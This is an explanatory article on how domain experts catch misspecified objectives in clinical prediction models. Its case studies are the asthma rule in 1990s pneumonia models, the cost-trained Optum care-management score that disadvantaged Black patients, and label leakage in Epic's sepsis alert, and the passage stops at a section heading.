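# How domain experts catch misspecified objectives that model developers miss

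## Objectives, proxies and why testing misses the error

Most machine-learning models predict or maximise a single quantity, called the objective. Developers choose this quantity, collect past cases in which they know its value, and train the model until its outputs fit those cases. People usually care about something else that is harder to write down, such as how ill a patient is or whether a comment hurts the person who reads it. Social scientists call this a construct. Databases don't record it directly, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The model learns to predict the label, which is the outcome recorded for each past case. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives some typical proxies: re-arrest for reoffending, supervisors' reviews for job performance, and the cost of medical care for medical need. The last of these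 misdirected a large US health programme.

An objective is misspecified when it differs from the construct in a way that makes decisions worse. Every proxy differs somewhat from its construct, and many of these differences are harmless. Misspecification is hard to find because the model does exactly what its developers trained it to do. Doctors, lawyers and other specialists have caught some misspecified objectives after the models had passed the developers' own tests. They have missed others, and in some cases the developers dispute that the objective was misspecified.

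### What a held-out test can detect

Developers usually check a model with a held-out test. Before training, they set aside a random part of the data, often 30%, and afterwards compare the model's predictions with the labels in that part. This works well for detecting whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but it is a poor way to find out whether the labels were the right thing to predict.

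Write *C* for the construct, *Y* for the label and *x* for whatever the model has as input about a case. Suppose the label equals the construct plus an error:

*Y* = *C* + *e*

With enough data, a model that minimises squared error settles on the average label for each set of inputs:

*f*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *x*] = E[*C* | *x*] + *b*(*x*)

where *b*(*x*) is the average error among cases that look like *x*. If *b*(*x*) is zero everywhere, the errors are noise and cancel out. If it is the same number for everybody, all predictions shift together and their order survives, which is enough for deciding who comes first. Trouble starts when *b*(*x*) differs from one sort of case to another. The model then pushes some groups up the ranking and others down for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct.

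The held-out cases come from the same records, so they have the same *b*(*x*). On those cases, *f* gets the best possible score. A model that predicted the construct perfectly would have a higher squared error than *f*, by the average of *b*(*x*)².

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a "label-matching conception of accuracy", which equates accuracy with agreement between predictions and labels. It is attractive because anyone can apply it. A developer can score a skin-cancer model against biopsy results by counting matches, without knowing anything about skin. But counting matches also gives the developer no reason to ask how the biopsy results were produced. Tal adds that cleaning the data does not help, because even with accurate labels and a representative sample, the person making the decision may want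 to know about a situation that the records do not describe.

### The pneumonia models

The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project on cost-effective health care at the University of Pittsburgh. It brought together machine-learning researchers, some from Carnegie Mellon University, and physicians who studied pneumonia. They wanted to identify patients whom a doctor could safely treat at home with antibiotics, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on data from 14,199 patients at 78 US hospitals, using 9,847 patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. About 11% of the patients had died.

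The construct was the danger of leaving a patient at home. The proxy was death in hospital, and the label was an entry of "alive" or "expired" in each patient's record. All of the patients had been inpatients. The researchers knew this was a problem and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home.

The models did well by the project's own measures. Of the 30% of patients that each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. More data would probably not have helped much, since the neural network had stopped improving appreciably after about 3,000 training cases. But these results don't show whether the label was right, because methods that fit the same label will tend to agree with each other and will reproduce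 any errors in it.

The developers also considered how serious each kind of mistake would be. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that produced if-then rules and was penalised more heavily for calling a patient low risk who then died than for the opposite mistake. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom the rules called low risk. With the penalty set at 30 to 1, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in that group, and 15 of them died. So the team had adjusted the objective, with medical advice, to fit the decision, but they had changed only how heavily errors were weighted, not what counted as an error.

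In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana describes a project for which he was training a neural network. The project's rule program unexpectedly produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. By his account, the modellers themselves noticed that the rule was odd, and he remarks that it takes no medical background to question it. They raised it at the next project meeting, where the doctors said the pattern was probably real. The doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they would have admitted such patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help early. Prompt and aggressive treatment had brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

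The pattern in the records was therefore true of patients whom doctors had treated as high risk. If a hospital had used it to decide which patients to send home, similar patients would have lost the treatment that made the pattern true.

The evidence for the asthma pattern is good, because Caruana and other colleagues found it again in the same data twenty years later. The doctors offered their explanation only as probable, and Caruana reports it that way. The 1995 paper prints two sample rules, neither about asthma, so the account of the discovery rests on Caruana's later recollection. No one was harmed, because no hospital used the model in this form.

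### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and replaces the choice between home and hospital with one between ordinary and intensive care. There are 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, 1,000 without, and 1,000 places in intensive care. Because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, they give 900 places to patients with asthma and 100 to the others, choosing at random within each group.

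| | With asthma | Without asthma | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate without intensive care | 20% | 10% | |
| Death rate with intensive care | 5% | 4% | |
| Deaths as doctors assign the places | 65 | 94 | 159 |
| Deaths if the places follow the model's ranking | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Deaths if the places all go to patients with asthma | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Patients with asthma are more likely to die under either kind of care, but their death rate in the records is 6.5%, compared with 9.4% for other patients. A model trained on the records will reproduce those figures, which will stay accurate for new patients treated the same way at the same hospital. If the hospital then gives its places to the patients with the higher predicted risk, all 1,000 go to people without asthma and 81 more people die than before.

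The test would not have revealed the error. A common score for models of this kind is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On these records, the harmful ranking has an AUC of about 0.55, while the correct ranking, which puts patients with asthma first, has an AUC of about 0.45, worse than guessing.

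Tal proposes that the model should instead have predicted the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care, which either of the table's first two rows could provide. For handing out places, though, the useful quantity is the difference between the rows, which is 15 percentage points for a patient with asthma and 6 for one without. Tal allows for this, noting that a doctor may want to compare predicted outcomes under several treatments. But no single patient's records contain either quantity, because each patient received only one kind of care.

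### Why the project set the neural network aside

The neural network was the most accurate model the project had, but the team decided not to use it on patients because they could not read the rules it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team could have dealt with the asthma problem alone by leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, dropping the variable, or changing those patients' labels. But if the rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, the network almost certainly had too, and it might have picked up others that the rules had missed. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, and the network advises sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers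 risk, but a person could find that weight and change it.

This caution probably sacrificed less accuracy than people usually say. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The larger gap appears to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which reports 0.863 and 0.774 on records of 2,287 other patients, with a broader outcome than death. Even there, the logistic regression's low score looks like bad luck. It reached 0.829 with 800 training cases but scored lower with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule program, which people could read, scored 0.851 in the same test, and its difference from the neural network was not statistically significant.

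In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and used the original split between training and test cases. Their method builds a prediction by adding up separate curves, one for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is death or survival, and *g* converts a probability to a scale on which the contributions add. A doctor can look at the curve for age or blood pressure and see what it adds to the predicted risk. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are accurate but hard to read. On these data, the readable model was no less accurate than the methods it was compared with.

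The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and said that the terms needed further investigation and probably repair. (In his 2017 accounts, Caruana names heart disease instead of chronic lung disease.) The curve for age jumped at about 86, and one explanation they considered was that doctors treat the very old differently. The jump may also be an accident of the data.

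Someone repairing such a model must judge whether to set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. By the argument from *b*(*x*), either change should make the held-out score slightly worse, because the test patients with asthma received the same good care as the training patients. A developer who looked only at the score would undo the repair. Caruana also warns, in his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), against deleting the variable before training. The graphs for the remaining variables can then change, because those variables are correlated with the missing one, and the pattern may survive in them unnoticed.

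He adds that an insurance company that wants to know how many of its pneumonia patients will die should keep the asthma term exactly as the model learned it, since those patients will in fact go on getting good care. The same model, trained on the same labels, is sound for the insurer but dangerous for deciding which patients to admit. An objective is misspecified when it doesn't match the particular decision it is used for, which is one reason people who know the decision have a chance of seeing the error.

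### Three errors that recur

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five sources of bias in proxy labels, including measurement error and the effects of the decision itself. Three broader categories are enough to sort most practical cases.

Sometimes the proxy measures something other than the objective. Re-arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends, and the cost of a person's care depends on whether they could get care. The remedy is to train on a different label, if one exists.

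In the pneumonia case, the outcome was accurate but treatment had already altered it, so a different column in the same database would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, and that doing so would be unethical. They proposed instead to randomise the doctors, giving some of them access to the model, and compare how their patients fared. This comparison tests decisions and can expose an error that a held-out test cannot. There is some evidence that tools of this type can pass such a test. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality prediction used less hospital care, with no harm to the patients' wellbeing.

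Better records only partly solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study had data on outpatients as well as inpatients. Their neural network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and 5 of the 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, also with 5 bad outcomes (1.8%). The model looks safer and cheaper, and the researchers estimated national savings of about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the comparison assumes that they would have done just as well at home, the same assumption as in 1997. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and called the analysis preliminary.

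The remaining error is a time horizon or a weighting that leaves out part of what people value. The 1997 label counted every patient discharged alive as a survivor, even one who died at home the next week. It also ignored every outcome except death. When Cooper and colleagues widened the outcome to include severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care, 79 of the 686 test patients had one of these "dire outcomes", and 57% of those 79 did not die. An objective based only on mortality therefore leaves out the benefit of preventing most of these outcomes. The UK score that ranks patients for donor livers similarly counts survival only up to five years.

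One model can have more than one of these errors, as the pneumonia models did. All of them can be present before anyone acts on a prediction, unlike the problem described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy that was adequate on past data can become inadequate in this way after release, when people or the training procedure start to optimize for it.

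### Who counts as a domain expert

A domain expert is someone whose knowledge comes from practising or studying the field where the model is used, rather than from building models. A lung specialist is a domain expert, and so is someone who has spent years reviewing loan applications, with or without a relevant degree.

In practice, the same person can be both a domain expert and a contributor to the model. Michael Fine, a physician whose research included pneumonia, co-authored all three Pittsburgh papers. He was among the clinical experts who cut more than 250 recorded items down to the 46 variables that the models could use, including asthma, and for the 2005 study he chose the range of risk thresholds that mattered for deciding where to treat a patient. It is therefore more useful to ask what knowledge people used to notice an error than which group they belonged to. Ordinary common sense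 was enough to notice that the asthma rule looked wrong, and the doctors' experience of how hospitals handle asthma explained it.

Having clinicians on the team was not enough by itself. They had helped choose the variables and had endorsed the caveat about inpatient data, but they had not singled out asthma in either step. They explained the pattern once a colleague showed them a one-line rule that they could read and disagree with.

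## The US health programme score that predicted cost instead of illness

Some patients have several chronic illnesses, such as diabetes and heart disease, and end up in hospital repeatedly. Many US health systems run care-management programmes for them, with dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems buy software that ranks their patients, then offer places to those near the top.

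Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used of these rankings. They did not name it, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Health systems bought the score to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much money each patient would cost in the coming year.

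The hospital in the study ran the score three times a year, as Ziad Obermeyer explains in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* (2023). Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors whether the programme would help their patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and it did not consider patients below that range. Obermeyer says the company put the number of people screened by this score at 70 million a year, and he gives 150 million for all scores built the same way. The 2019 paper cites an industry estimate of roughly 200 million for the whole class of scores.

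### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the results. For each patient, the researchers had the score and the insurance claims data used to calculate it, which included diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race. They also had bills and medical records from the following year, which showed the patient's actual costs and health.

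They checked whether people with the same score turned out to be equally ill. If *R* is the score and *H* is a measure of health in the following year, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Conditions are counted only if doctors have diagnosed them, so the researchers also looked at test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Their diabetes was also worse, by a margin that corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

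The researchers then replaced *H* with spending, and the difference almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the score against spending, which its developers had trained it to predict, would have found it accurate for both groups.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. On average, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than one with the same specific conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same cost, and so the same score. The health system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and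 colleagues suggest several causes, including travel, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors treating Black patients differently, but their data cannot separate these.

A hospital that compared average scores by race would have seen no sign that the ranking held Black patients back. Black patients in the sample scored slightly higher on average than White patients (52nd percentile against 50th) because they were much sicker (1.9 conditions each against 1.2) and cost somewhat more in total.

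To express the gap in programme places, the researchers simulated a correction. They swapped White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, which are not available when a score is calculated. The simulation also left out sick White patients whom the score had ranked too low.

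### Changing the label

As a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same method, leaving race out of each and changing only the label. The labels were total spending, "avoidable" spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in held-out data.

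| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the label it was trained on better than the others do, so a developer who compared them on total spending would choose the one trained on total spending. That model selects the fewest Black patients. Training on chronic conditions instead nearly doubles the Black share, though that share is still well below 46.5%.

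The authors describe the three models' performance as notably similar. That seems to overstate the similarity slightly, since the third model's top group accounts for about a quarter less spending than the first's, a difference an insurer would notice. On avoidable spending, the first and third models are nearly equal, and the model trained to predict it does better than both.

### The developer's replication and its objection

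The researchers contacted the company only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758.

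This is the source of the widely reported "84% reduction in bias". It measures the fall in the number of surplus illnesses among Black patients at equal scores. It does not measure how many more Black patients would get a place, or whether anyone's health would improve. About a sixth of the excess remained, perhaps because the new label still included cost. (Chakradhar (2019), in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, attributes the 84% to retraining on biological data, which does not match the paper.)

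Optum publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The hospital's enrolment figures give this objection little support. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each level of the score, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of the population's chronic illness, against 3.4% for the random draw. Eligibility rules and other administrative matters also affected who joined, so this is an imperfect test of doctors' judgement,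 but whatever the doctors contributed corrected very little of the error.

### Who noticed, and why others had not

Obermeyer is an emergency physician, and two of his co-authors worked in hospital medicine and health policy. The fourth author, Sendhil Mullainathan, is an economist who had studied discrimination for years. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he describes an early experiment in which he and a colleague sent employers thousands of CVs with randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names.

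The two men remember the starting point a little differently. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that cost had seemed a poor training target because the team cared about who would get sick, and he links this view to his work as a doctor. Mullainathan told Chakradhar that they wanted to know whether a widely used algorithm was biased. He added that the direction of the bias was not obvious beforehand. If the health system serves Black patients badly, they should be sicker, and a score meant to identify sick people should flag them more often. Medical experience may well have prompted the doubt about cost, but the team needed the data to learn whom the error hurt and by how much.

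Few people could have run that comparison, because companies usually keep such models secret and outsiders can only infer how they work from their outputs. The team had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later records. The company had not paid them and had no agreement with them limiting what they could publish.

Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Obermeyer told the engineering society IEEE EMBS that health providers knew about such disparities and worked against them, but nobody had used that knowledge to question spending as a label.

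In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Actuaries are experts in what patients cost, and by that standard they had no reason to object. The people who bought the scores for hospitals were, in Obermeyer's experience, deeply committed to equity. But many developers claim that their cost predictors predict "health risks" or "health needs", according to his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024). A primary care doctor saw only patients who had already scored above the 55th percentile, one at a time, and could not tell who was missing.

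*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure and cleared the model. That is right if the check compares predicted with actual use of care. But the test that exposed the problem was also quite conventional. It compared outcomes at equal scores, using illness as the outcome instead of spending. Someone had to think of comparing illness and have the records to do it.

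### When cost is a reasonable target

Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice of cost reasonable, because sicker patients generally cost more and the programmes are partly meant to save money. Cost is also convenient. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, 2019) that it summarises many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

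For some purposes, people do want to predict cost. An insurer needs to when setting next year's budget, just as the insurer in the pneumonia example needed the asthma term. Risk adjustment also uses predicted cost, to move money towards insurers whose members are likely to be expensive. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the record of a February 2024 hearing, the economist Katherine Baicker describes risk adjustment as a way to deter insurers from enrolling only healthy people. Predicted spending is a more natural target here, although payments based on it will be too low for any group that already gets too little care.

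The defence is weaker for care management, even if the only aim is to save money. These programmes save money by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable spending is therefore a better target than total spending, and using it in the experiment raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

Chronic illness is itself a proxy for how much each patient would gain from the programme, which is what a hospital wants to know. Patient records don't contain that information, as with intensive care for pneumonia. Developers assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and the 2019 study relies on that assumption without testing it. The assumption could fail for people too ill for extra appointments to help. Counts of diagnoses also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients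 are more often undiagnosed, the study has understated the gap, and a model trained on diagnoses will repeat part of the error. Obermeyer suggests using measurements, such as blood pressure in people who had it taken, which depend less on how much care a patient received.

### What happened to the scores

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth soon after the study appeared. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. Two senators wrote to major insurers. Obermeyer and his colleagues worked with Optum without pay, hoping to put a better label into a future version.

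Other insurers and government programmes then asked the team to examine their scores. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that every score that predicted cost was biased, and that he expected the same remedy to work. Most of these organisations had no list of the algorithms they used, and none had anyone responsible for them. When the team suggested making a list and checking each algorithm against its purpose, all of the organisations said it sounded like a lot of work. They had come forward themselves, so they may not be typical.

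At the 2024 Senate Finance Committee hearing, more than four years after publication, Obermeyer could not say whether Optum was selling the rebuilt score or the original. He said that he had seen no evidence of companies withdrawing their cost predictors, and that none had publicly disavowed them. The committee's chairman estimated that 100 million patients were still facing biased algorithms, but Obermeyer had confirmed only that the scores were still in use.

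### Later work on spending as a label

Since then, researchers have studied what else goes wrong when a model learns from spending. Developers often assume that more inputs can only help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can fail. With *C* for the construct and *Y* for the label as before, let *X* be the inputs a model already has and *Z* a new one. If the model is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives better predictions of *C* whenever

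Cov(*C*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)

have opposite signs. As an invented example, take two patients with the same past spending, one of whom lives far from any clinic. The distant patient is probably sicker, having run up the same bills in spite of the journey, but will probably cost less next year for the same reason. Adding distance to the model improves its predictions of cost and worsens its predictions of need. A developer who can see only the spending data would keep it.

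Other researchers have tried to make bad labels easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the care-management problem. The method compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The goal is to choose the label with the least racial bias. A hospital could do this before training a full model, but someone would still have to propose the labels and decide which groups to compare.

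Which groups are compared matters more than the 2019 study could show. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) compares two models of care-management patients that differ only in whether they were trained to predict cost or health. Training on health instead of cost narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 chronic conditions per patient, in a population that averaged 1.35. The cost model also had a larger error, unrelated to race. It overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, so a man had to be sicker than a woman to get the same score. The health model did not have this gap.

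## The hospital sepsis alert trained on doctors' own reactions

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the patient's own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors often can't tell early on who has sepsis. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, explains in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that the symptoms are vague and doctors still miss many cases.

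Hospitals use software that monitors every patient's record and alerts staff when someone's risk of sepsis rises. The alert is useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis, but even a correct alert adds almost nothing once a doctor has sent blood to the laboratory and started antibiotics.

More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems, which released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

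### What Epic counted as sepsis

Epic developed the model on records from three health care organisations. Epic identified patients with sepsis by billing codes, which record the diagnoses a hospital charges for, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, criticises both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. On timing, he says Epic in effect trained the model to predict only the cases that clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them, although clinicians are known to miss some.

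The construct here is sepsis that a doctor could treat sooner if warned. Epic's label differs from it in two ways. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised probably has no billing code for it, so the model learns to treat similar patients as low risk. For patients who do have a code, the model learns what tends to precede a doctor's intervention, including the doctor's own earlier steps. A doctor may first measure lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, and order antibiotics an hour later. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain part of the answer. In the pneumonia project, doctors' treatment had altered the outcome, but here their suspicions could also enter the model as data.

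Leakage can make a model look much better than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose doctors order a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria, for 70% of patients with sepsis and 10% of everyone else. A rule that scores patients 1 if a doctor has ordered a culture and 0 otherwise gives doctors no new information, yet it has a respectable AUC of 0.80. Before doctors order any cultures, every patient scores 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

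### The 2021 study at Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published an external validation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. An external validation tests a model on data, and often with outcome definitions, that its developer did not choose. The researchers used scores the model had already produced in routine use at their own hospital. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the data covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations over ten months in 2018 and 2019.

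They replaced Epic's definition of sepsis with criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Medicare criteria require a failing organ and signs of inflammation throughout the body. The CDC criteria require organ failure, a blood culture and sustained antibiotic treatment, so they still depend partly on what doctors do, but not on how the hospital bills.

By this definition, the model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and at a threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and sepsis occurred in only 12% of those. Singh calculated that staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would evaluate 8 patients for every case they found. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 for the same policy. If staff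 re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the figure would be 109.

Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the model missed. They were therefore recognising many cases without its help.

### Scoring only the predictions made before treatment

According to Michigan's summary, the 2021 study discarded scores issued after a clinician had intervened. A later Michigan paper puts the cut-off at the time the patient met the sepsis criteria, which is often after a clinician has intervened. The 0.63 could therefore still include scores that drew on doctors' orders. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

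They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had issued before a cut-off and calculated the AUC from those scores. They then moved the cut-off earlier. The last row of the table excludes every score issued after the first order for a lactate test, blood culture, antibiotics or fluids. They took such an order as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
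|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the definition of sepsis stay the same from row to row, so the decline comes from excluding later scores. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Excluding only scores issued after a blood culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding only those issued after a fluid order lowered it to 0.61. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so we would expect the larger drop for cultures if the model relied on their suspicions.

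The decline may also have another cause, since the record contains less information of every kind earlier in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the time of the first relevant order and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so about 60% of the decline in Epic's model may come from having less data. The remaining 0.06 is a better estimate of the part due to doctors' orders, but it is rough because nursing scores may also reflect concern about a patient.

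The method may also underestimate both models. Patients without sepsis had more chances to reach a high score because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission. This could explain an AUC slightly below 0.5, the value expected from chance. Even so, the study found no sign that the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it.

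*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with timing in Houston. The study examined 145,885 visits during 2023. Among the 2,253 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's case for the model

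Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson said the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives" and cited work at Prisma Health in South Carolina. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also discussed how hospitals set their alert thresholds, and pointed to 183 patients whose sepsis might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

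The 183 patients are the strongest evidence in this defence, because they are the people an alert is meant to help. They were about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study, and there was about one of them for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The argument about thresholds is weaker. A hospital can choose a different threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more cases, and the AUC stays the same because it covers all thresholds.

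Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Results from Prisma Health support his view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Dutta and colleagues report that researchers there measured an AUC of 0.83 for the same model when they used diagnosis codes to define sepsis. Epic's figures therefore look reproducible under its own definition, though differences between the hospitals may also explain part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63.

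The evidence on patients' health is mixed. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, found that the odds of death from sepsis at Prisma Health were 44% lower after the hospital introduced the score. They call the study "hypothesis generating", since it compared one hospital before and after the change. Dutta and colleagues add that a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes another study in which patients whose doctors received alerts got antibiotics sooner and left hospital earlier. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

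An inaccurate alert can still help if it makes staff look again at a patient. This would be a good reason to use the model, but its AUC does not measure this benefit.

### The pooled score of 0.65

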